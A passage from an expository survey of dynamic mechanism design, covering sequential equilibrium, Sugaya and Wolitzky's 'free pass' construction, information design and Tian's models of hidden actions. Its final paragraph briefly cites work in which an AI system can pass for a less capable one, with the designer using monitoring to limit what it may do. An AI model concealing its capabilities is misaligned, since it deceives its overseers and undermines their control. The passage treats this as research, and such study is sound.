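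These results assume an infinite horizon and an agent who cares only about her long-run average payoff, so no finite run of gains or losses matters to her. They also require the principal to remember past reports. If he offers the same mechanism every period and ignores those reports, the ordinary condition for each type applies again. Participation is also easier to secure, because the principal can exclude an agent forever once she refuses to take part. She therefore compares the average values of staying and leaving, even in a period when her current type would prefer to leave.

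When the parties can use money, the weaker condition does not let the principal achieve any additional physical allocations. David Rahman showed that an allocation has no profitable undetectable deviation exactly when some system of prices would make it incentive compatible in the ordinary sense. In the example, any price between 1 and 3 has the same effect as the statistical test, because only an agent with a value of 3 will pay it.

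The agent also learns from the record. Suppose demand is equally likely to be low or high, and only the seller knows which. The buyer values the good at ½ or 1, and the probability of the higher value is 1/3 when demand is low and 2/3 when it is high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high. A buyer who doesn't know the state of demand expects a net gain of zero from this offer, whichever value she has, so she accepts and the seller takes the entire surplus. If the state and the offer stay the same, this works only once, because a buyer who has paid 1.5 knows she will face the same price again and never comes back. Doval and Smolin prove that keeping a record of reports weakens the principal's incentive constraints but makes him no better at hiding what he knows.

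## Which outcomes survive consistent beliefs, 2007 to 2026

Most models of dynamic contracts have either one agent or several agents who only report, so no agent has to interpret an event that should never happen in equilibrium. When several agents have private information and also choose actions, at least one of them usually has to interpret such an event. Myerson's 1986 theorem identified the outcomes that can be implemented in these games, but it allows players to believe that several mistakes had a common cause. Sequential equilibrium requires them to treat mistakes as independent, and theorists did not know whether it permits the same outcomes until Sugaya and Wolitzky's work.

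### Whether to blame the mediator

A player who receives a recommendation that should never have been sent can suspect another player or the mediator. *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* (Gerardi and Myerson, 2005; journal publication 2007) shows what players can still achieve if they may never suspect the mediator. In its one-period games, the players report their types, each receives a message, and they all act at once.

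Off-path recommendations matter in such a game only if some combinations of types are impossible. For example, if a buyer and a seller have both seen a good's quality, but one reports "high" and the other "low", someone has lied, and whatever the mediator recommends next is off the path. If every combination is possible, an honest player can attribute any recommendation to the others' types, so every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome.

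In their first example, player 1 chooses *a*, *b* or *c*, and player 2 only reports. Each player's type is *t* or *v*. They are never both *v*, and the other three combinations are equally likely. The payoffs, player 1's first, are these:

| Types of players 1 and 2 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*, *t* | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| *t*, *v* | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| *v*, *t* | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

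Suppose the mediator wants player 1 to take her best action in each row. A player 2 of type *t* is then tempted to claim *v*, because this gets him 2 instead of 0 when player 1's type is *t*. The mediator can deter him by recommending *a* whenever both players claim *v*. Player 2 then gets 2 or −1 from lying and 0 or 1 from honesty, an average of 0.5 either way. But a player 1 of type *v* knows that player 2's type is *t*. She gets −1 from *a* and 1 from *b*, so she disobeys, regardless of who she thinks caused the recommendation. Without the threat, communication is useless in this game, and player 1's expected payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

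No belief could have supported that threat. In another of Gerardi and Myerson's examples, a belief can support the threat, but only if the mediator can make mistakes. Player 2 now chooses between *d* and *e*. Player 1 must be willing to carry out a punishment that is optimal for her only if she is certain that player 2 has a particular type and will choose *e*. A player 2 of that type prefers *d* if he thinks she might punish him, and is otherwise indifferent between *d* and *e*.

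- If the mediator can err, player 1 can believe that an honest player 2 received his usual recommendation, *e*, while she received hers by mistake. Player 2 suspects nothing and chooses *e*, so punishing is optimal.
- If the mediator cannot err, player 1 has to believe that player 2 sent a wrong report. But player 2 knows what he sent. If that report could lead her to punish him, he chooses *d*, and punishing is no longer optimal.

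With three or more players, ruling out mistakes by the mediator loses no outcomes in these one-period games, because the players' mistakes can serve the same purpose. Gerardi and Myerson have each player report a whole number along with her type. The mediator has a numbered list of plans and uses the one that matches the second-highest number reported. Everyone is supposed to report 1, which selects the intended plan, and no player can change the plan alone. A player who receives a strange recommendation can believe that two others reported higher numbers by mistake. Neither of those two knows about the other's mistake, so both carry on as usual.

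Extra messages can be necessary with two players as well. In a third example, player 1 must sometimes obey *a*, which requires her to put a probability between 2/3 and 8/9 on one type of player 2, and sometimes *b*, which requires a probability between 1/9 and 1/3 on that type. In a direct mechanism, a coin toss after the same false report chooses between the two recommendations, so she holds the same belief after either. Gerardi and Myerson add two messages that player 2 sends only by mistake, one leading to *a* and the other to *b*. If the first type is more likely to send the message leading to *a*, and the other type the message leading to *b*, her belief can be 3/4 after *a* and 1/4 after *b*, and she obeys both.

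Gerardi and Myerson also give a procedure for finding every surviving outcome in two-player games. It is laborious, and they suggest that letting the mediator make mistakes may be simpler in most applications.

### The free pass

Sugaya and Wolitzky do let him make mistakes. In their definition of sequential equilibrium he errs independently each time he sends a message, just as the players err when they act. Direct mechanisms can still fail. Their three-period example needs only two players, and the supplier and the inspector can take the parts:

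1. The supplier delivers to site A, delivers to site B, or sabotages the order (action C).
2. She privately learns whether the goods were urgent (signal *p*) or not (signal *n*), with equal odds. The mediator then audits site A or site B.
3. The mediator and the inspector learn whether the audit found her delivery, and the inspector decides whether to fine her.

She gains 1 if the audit misses her, which it always does if she commits sabotage. She loses 1 if the inspector fines her and 3 if she commits sabotage. Sabotage is strictly dominated, because it gives her at most −2, while delivering gives her at least −1. The inspector loses 1 if he fines her, unless she sabotaged urgent goods, when he loses nothing.

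The mediator wants to name a site at random, have her deliver there, and have the inspector audit that site without imposing a fine, which would give her 0. Since she knows where he will audit, she could deliver to the other site and gain 1, and only a fine that is sure to follow cancels that gain. With the fine in place, the plan is a Nash equilibrium. The fine is credible only if the inspector is certain that she chose C and saw *p*. If he had any doubt, he would expect to lose something by fining her and nothing by not fining her.

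In a direct mechanism with honest and obedient players, he can never be certain:

1. The mediator never recommends C, even by mistake, because the supplier would not obey. If she sabotages the order, she has therefore just heard "A" or "B".
2. After sabotage, only the chance of a fine still matters to her. She will report both *n* and *p* honestly only if that chance is the same for each.
3. The chance must also be positive. Otherwise she could choose a site by tossing a coin, claim sabotage afterwards, escape every fine and earn 1/2 on average.
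4. Since *n* and *p* are equally likely, a recommendation to fine is as likely to follow sabotage with *n* as sabotage with *p*. The inspector's belief in C and *p* therefore cannot exceed 1/2, and he refuses to fine.

Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this with one more message, a "free pass", which the mediator sends only by mistake, with probability 1/*k*, where *k* grows without limit. He then recommends no fine whatever the supplier reports, except that with probability 1/*k* he errs again and recommends a fine if she reports C and *p*. Her report almost never matters, so she has no reason to lie. After a free pass she slips into sabotage with probability 1/*k*, whereas after an ordinary instruction she slips into each wrong action with probability only 1/*k*⁴.

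An inspector who sees that the audit missed her and hears "fine" has two explanations to compare:

- The mediator sent a free pass, she slipped into sabotage, the goods were urgent, and the mediator erred again. This has probability 1/*k* × 1/*k* × 1/2 × 1/*k*, or 1/(2*k*³).
- She received an ordinary instruction and slipped, either to the other site or into sabotage. This has a probability of about 2/*k*⁴.

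He puts the probability of urgent sabotage at about 97 per cent when *k* is 100 and at 99.7 per cent when *k* is 1,000. In the limit he is certain of it, so he fines her and the plan works.

The inspector has to believe a far-fetched story in which the mediator accidentally promised the supplier immunity, she accidentally took an action that lowered her payoff by 3, she confessed, and the mediator accidentally broke his promise. Sequential equilibrium requires these mistakes to be independent and vanishingly rare, but they need not be sensible. Anyone who thought the inspector should not believe in sabotage in the simpler game has the same reason to object here.

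In this example the mediator could use the instruction "sabotage" as the free pass and keep the mechanism direct, as long as everyone understood that the supplier would not obey that instruction. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example so that the mediator also needs "sabotage" for its ordinary purpose, and then only a message outside the usual list can serve as the free pass. In a 2019 draft, they add that the failure persists under small changes to the payoffs and the intended outcome.

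### One extra message is enough

The revelation principle therefore fails for sequential equilibrium, but Myerson's list of outcomes is still correct. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that players can reach an outcome in sequential equilibrium, with some system of communication, if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium outcome of a direct mechanism in which nobody takes a codominated action. One extra message from the mediator to each player in each period is always enough to implement such an outcome.

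A principal can therefore use Myerson's calculation to find what he can achieve, without having to design the free pass. In the example, sabotage is codominated but the fine is not, because fining is optimal for the inspector after C and *p*.

The hard part of the proof is showing that every outcome on Myerson's list survives when mistakes are independent. Myerson could let the mediator's mistakes coincide with players' mistakes that were unknown to the mediator. If mistakes are independent, the mediator can link his recommendations to a player's mistake only if she reports it. A player who expects punishment will not report her mistake, but the free pass gives her a reason to be honest.

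The construction starts from an equilibrium of the game without a mediator, in which each player takes every action by mistake with probability at least ε. The mediator imitates this equilibrium, but with probability √ε he sends a player the free pass instead of a recommendation. She then follows her old strategy and makes a mistake with probability √ε. If ε is 0.0001, for instance, each of these two probabilities is one in a hundred. From the other players' point of view, she still makes a mistake with probability √ε × √ε = ε, as before.

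The mediator now learns about the slips from honest reports. Even more rarely, he recommends actions that only a particular belief would justify, and he sets the probabilities so that a player who receives such a recommendation holds that belief. Sugaya and Wolitzky then mix this arrangement into the intended equilibrium with a vanishing weight, as Myerson did with his auxiliary one.

A player may also be surprised more than once. Suppose the inspector receives a strange recommendation in March and obeys it because of what he then believes about the mediator's plan. In May he receives another that does not fit that plan. Sugaya and Wolitzky add a further layer of mistakes, so that he concludes the March recommendation was a mistake and the May one reflects the real plan. He therefore obeys again, though he may regret having obeyed in March.

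### Where a direct mechanism still works

In several large classes of games, the mediator does not need the extra message. In most of these classes, every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome.

| Class | Is a direct mechanism enough for sequential equilibrium? | Are Nash and sequential outcomes the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | Yes | Yes |
| One agent | Yes | Yes |
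| Social learning | Yes | Yes |
| Pure hidden information | Yes | Yes |
| Pure hidden action | Yes | No |

**Full support** means that no player can ever be sure that someone else has deviated. For example, if honest work sometimes produced a bad result, an inspector who saw one would still be on the equilibrium path, where Nash equilibrium already requires his response to be optimal. The only off-path histories follow a player's own deviation, and these do not affect which outcomes survive.

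**One agent** is a special case, since the only deviations are her own. Many models of hidden effort belong here.

In **social learning** games, each player acts in a single period and cares only about her own action and an unknown state of the world. For example, an app might send some drivers down an untested road so that later drivers can learn whether it is faster. Later drivers' responses to a surprise cannot reward or punish earlier drivers, so one can change those responses freely. In the 2019 draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky warn that this no longer holds if commuters choose routes repeatedly and delay one another. A direct mechanism may then fail, although the list of achievable outcomes remains correct.

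Under pure hidden information, agents report types and take no actions, as in Townsend's insurance model and most dynamic screening models. The only threats are allocations, which the committed principal carries out himself. Agents have no codominated actions to exclude, so every Nash equilibrium outcome survives.

A game has **pure hidden action** if payoffs add up across periods and signals depend only on the previous period's actions and do not affect payoffs. Finitely repeated games with known payoffs belong to this class. In these games, whether a belief can justify an action does not depend on what happened earlier, so the mediator does not need confessions. But he may still be unable to justify a threat that Nash equilibrium allows. In the supplier's game without sabotage, for example, working is a Nash equilibrium outcome, but the fine that supports it is not credible. Once sabotage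 is possible, the value of a fine depends on an earlier action, so the game no longer belongs to this class.

The difficulties with direct mechanisms therefore matter most when there are several agents, they have private information, and they also choose actions.

### What changes for work that uses PBE

Applied papers usually restrict attention to direct mechanisms and look for a PBE. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this is sound in finite games if PBE means conditional probability PBE, their permissive version. The revelation principle then holds, and the mediator may recommend any action that is not codominated. Because players can assume that mistakes are connected, the mediator does not need the free pass to get a player to confess. The table compares this version with the alternatives.

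| Equilibrium concept | Are honesty and obedience in a direct mechanism enough? | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | All those that some threat supports, credible or not |
| Conditional probability PBE | Yes | Nash outcomes without codominated actions |
| Sequential, mediator can err | Not always | The same as for conditional probability PBE |
| Sequential, mediator cannot err | Not always | Sometimes fewer |

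A researcher who insists on both sequential equilibrium and an obedient direct mechanism can thus rule out outcomes that the principal can implement. In the free-pass example, they would wrongly conclude that the supplier must earn something.

The theorem also makes the dispute over how to define PBE much less important. Any definition at least as strict as the conditional probability version, and no stricter than sequential equilibrium, permits the same outcomes when the mediator can choose how players communicate. This range includes several definitions that forbid players to signal what they don't know. The mediator's messages can create the correlation that a looser definition lets players assume. In a game without a mediator, the definitions can still lead to different outcomes. The theorem also doesn't cover concepts stricter than sequential equilibrium, such as those that rule out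 pointless deviations.

The proof covers only finite games, partly because sequential equilibrium has no settled definition for infinite ones. This restriction is serious because much of dynamic mechanism design uses a continuum of types to derive the envelope formula. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that the revelation principle for conditional probability PBE extends to infinite games under suitable technical conditions. A proof would need a new way to represent beliefs, because Myerson's description of them as limits does not work in infinite games. Sugaya and Wolitzky also leave open the case of games that do not divide into common periods.

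The other assumption is that the mediator can err. If he cannot, as in Gerardi and Myerson's model, the results for full support, one agent and social learning still hold. With pure hidden information, the mediator can implement outcomes arbitrarily close to any Nash equilibrium outcome. The assumption can hold even when the mediator is a computer program, because it concerns what players may suspect, and people can suspect a program of having a bug.

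### A mediator who sees everything

So far the mediator has learned about the players' actions only from their reports. In *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, by Miltiadis Makris and Ludovic Renou, he knows every past action, signal and state. They use this mediator to find every outcome that could occur when an outsider knows the rules of a game but not what the players will learn during it. In a central bank's weekly loan auctions, for example, the rules are public but the information that banks receive is not.

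In their opening example, player 1 chooses T or B, and then player 2 chooses L or R. The payoffs, player 1's first, are these:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 learns nothing about player 1's choice, she plays B, he plays R, and each gets 1. If he sees her choice, she plays T, he plays L, and each gets 2. An all-knowing mediator can raise player 1's average payoff to 2.5. The mediator tosses a coin, tells her to play T or B accordingly, and recommends L to player 2 if she obeys and R if she doesn't. When player 2 hears "L", he thinks T and B are equally likely and expects 1 from either action, so he obeys. When player 1 hears "T", she gets 2 by obeying, but if she switches to B, player 2 hears "R" and she gets 1. She can't average more than 2.5 under any information arrangement, because player 2 can always secure 1 by playing R.

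Player 2 hears "R" only off the path, and he is willing to obey if he assigns B a probability of at least 1/2. This belief is far easier to accept than the one about urgent sabotage, since B is the action player 1 would be tempted to take.

A mediator who relied on reports could not achieve any of this. Player 1 would play B whenever she was told to play T, and then report that she had played T. The only possible outcome would be B and R.

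Makris and Renou prove that the equilibrium outcomes with an all-knowing mediator are exactly those that some additional information could produce. They imagine an extra player who sees everything, has no stake in the game and reports to an ordinary mediator. She has no reason to lie, so the usual revelation principle turns her reports and the mediator's messages into recommendations. The argument works for Nash equilibrium, weak PBE and conditional probability PBE. It does not extend directly to sequential equilibrium because it relies on a revelation principle.

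The extra information must concern things that have already happened. In another example, a single player succeeds if a later event turns out well. Her first action succeeds with probability 1/2 and her second with probability 1/6, so she can do no better than 1/2. Suppose she first sees a signal that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After 0, the first action always succeeds. After 1, it always fails, but the second action succeeds with probability 1/3. Averaged over the signal, each action has its original odds, yet a player who follows the signal succeeds with probability 2/3. Because the signal changes the odds of the later event, it does more than inform her, and even an all-knowing mediator in the original game could not match that result.

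### When actions create information

In all these games, nature's rules determine what players can learn, and the mediator decides how much of it to pass on. In *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026), the principal chooses both the technology that produces information and the rules for disclosing it, and the agents' hidden actions affect what that technology reveals. For example, a lender might choose an accounting system for a borrower whose private effort determines how much evidence the system generates.

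In each period, agents learn their types and signals and report to the mechanism. The mechanism publicly announces recommendations and payments, and the agents then act in private. Their actions, whether or not they follow the recommendations, determine their next evidence and types. Making the announcements public limits what the mechanism can achieve, because in games such as Aumann's the players do better if the mediator keeps each recommendation private.

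Tian's solution concept, joint perfect Bayesian equilibrium, requires that no agent can gain by changing her later reports and actions together, either when she is about to report or when she has just heard the recommendation. Testing for lies and disobedience separately would not be enough because, as with shirking and saving, an agent might gain by combining the two even if she would gain from neither alone.

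The agents report their entire private histories, including past actions, as they did to Townsend's computer. Reporting only the current type may not be enough, because an agent who disobeyed last month may have learned something that an obedient agent with the same type did not. Full reports let Tian allow types that depend on the distant past and on other agents' types. The revelation principle then holds under conditions meant to ensure that actions lead to the same later information in the direct mechanism as in the original one. The model also requires that expected payoffs be finite, that an optimal action exist at every point, and that the distant future have little effect on payoffs.

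For agents whose payoffs do not depend directly on others' types, Tian combines obedience with versions of the envelope formula and integral monotonicity. Hidden information adds a rent to the principal's costs, as in the sales contracts of Pavan and colleagues, but hidden action shrinks the set of actions he can induce. When he faces both problems, his total loss can be larger or smaller than the sum of the losses each would cause alone. Choosing the best disclosure rule one period at a time can fail to produce the best overall policy, because what agents will learn later affects how they act now.

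After an unexpected event, joint perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires only that an agent's beliefs fit what the agent has observed and give no weight to histories that the model makes impossible. Conditional probability PBE also links an agent's beliefs at different histories to one another and to other agents' beliefs. A threat that works in Tian's model might therefore fail under a stricter concept. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem doesn't settle whether it would, because the theorem covers finite games and Tian's types lie in intervals.

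Researchers have begun to apply such models to AI agents. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian 2026) builds on a one-period model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, in which a capable system can pass for a less capable one but not the reverse. Tian lets the system's private characteristics change over time and lets the designer use monitoring results to decide what the system may do next.
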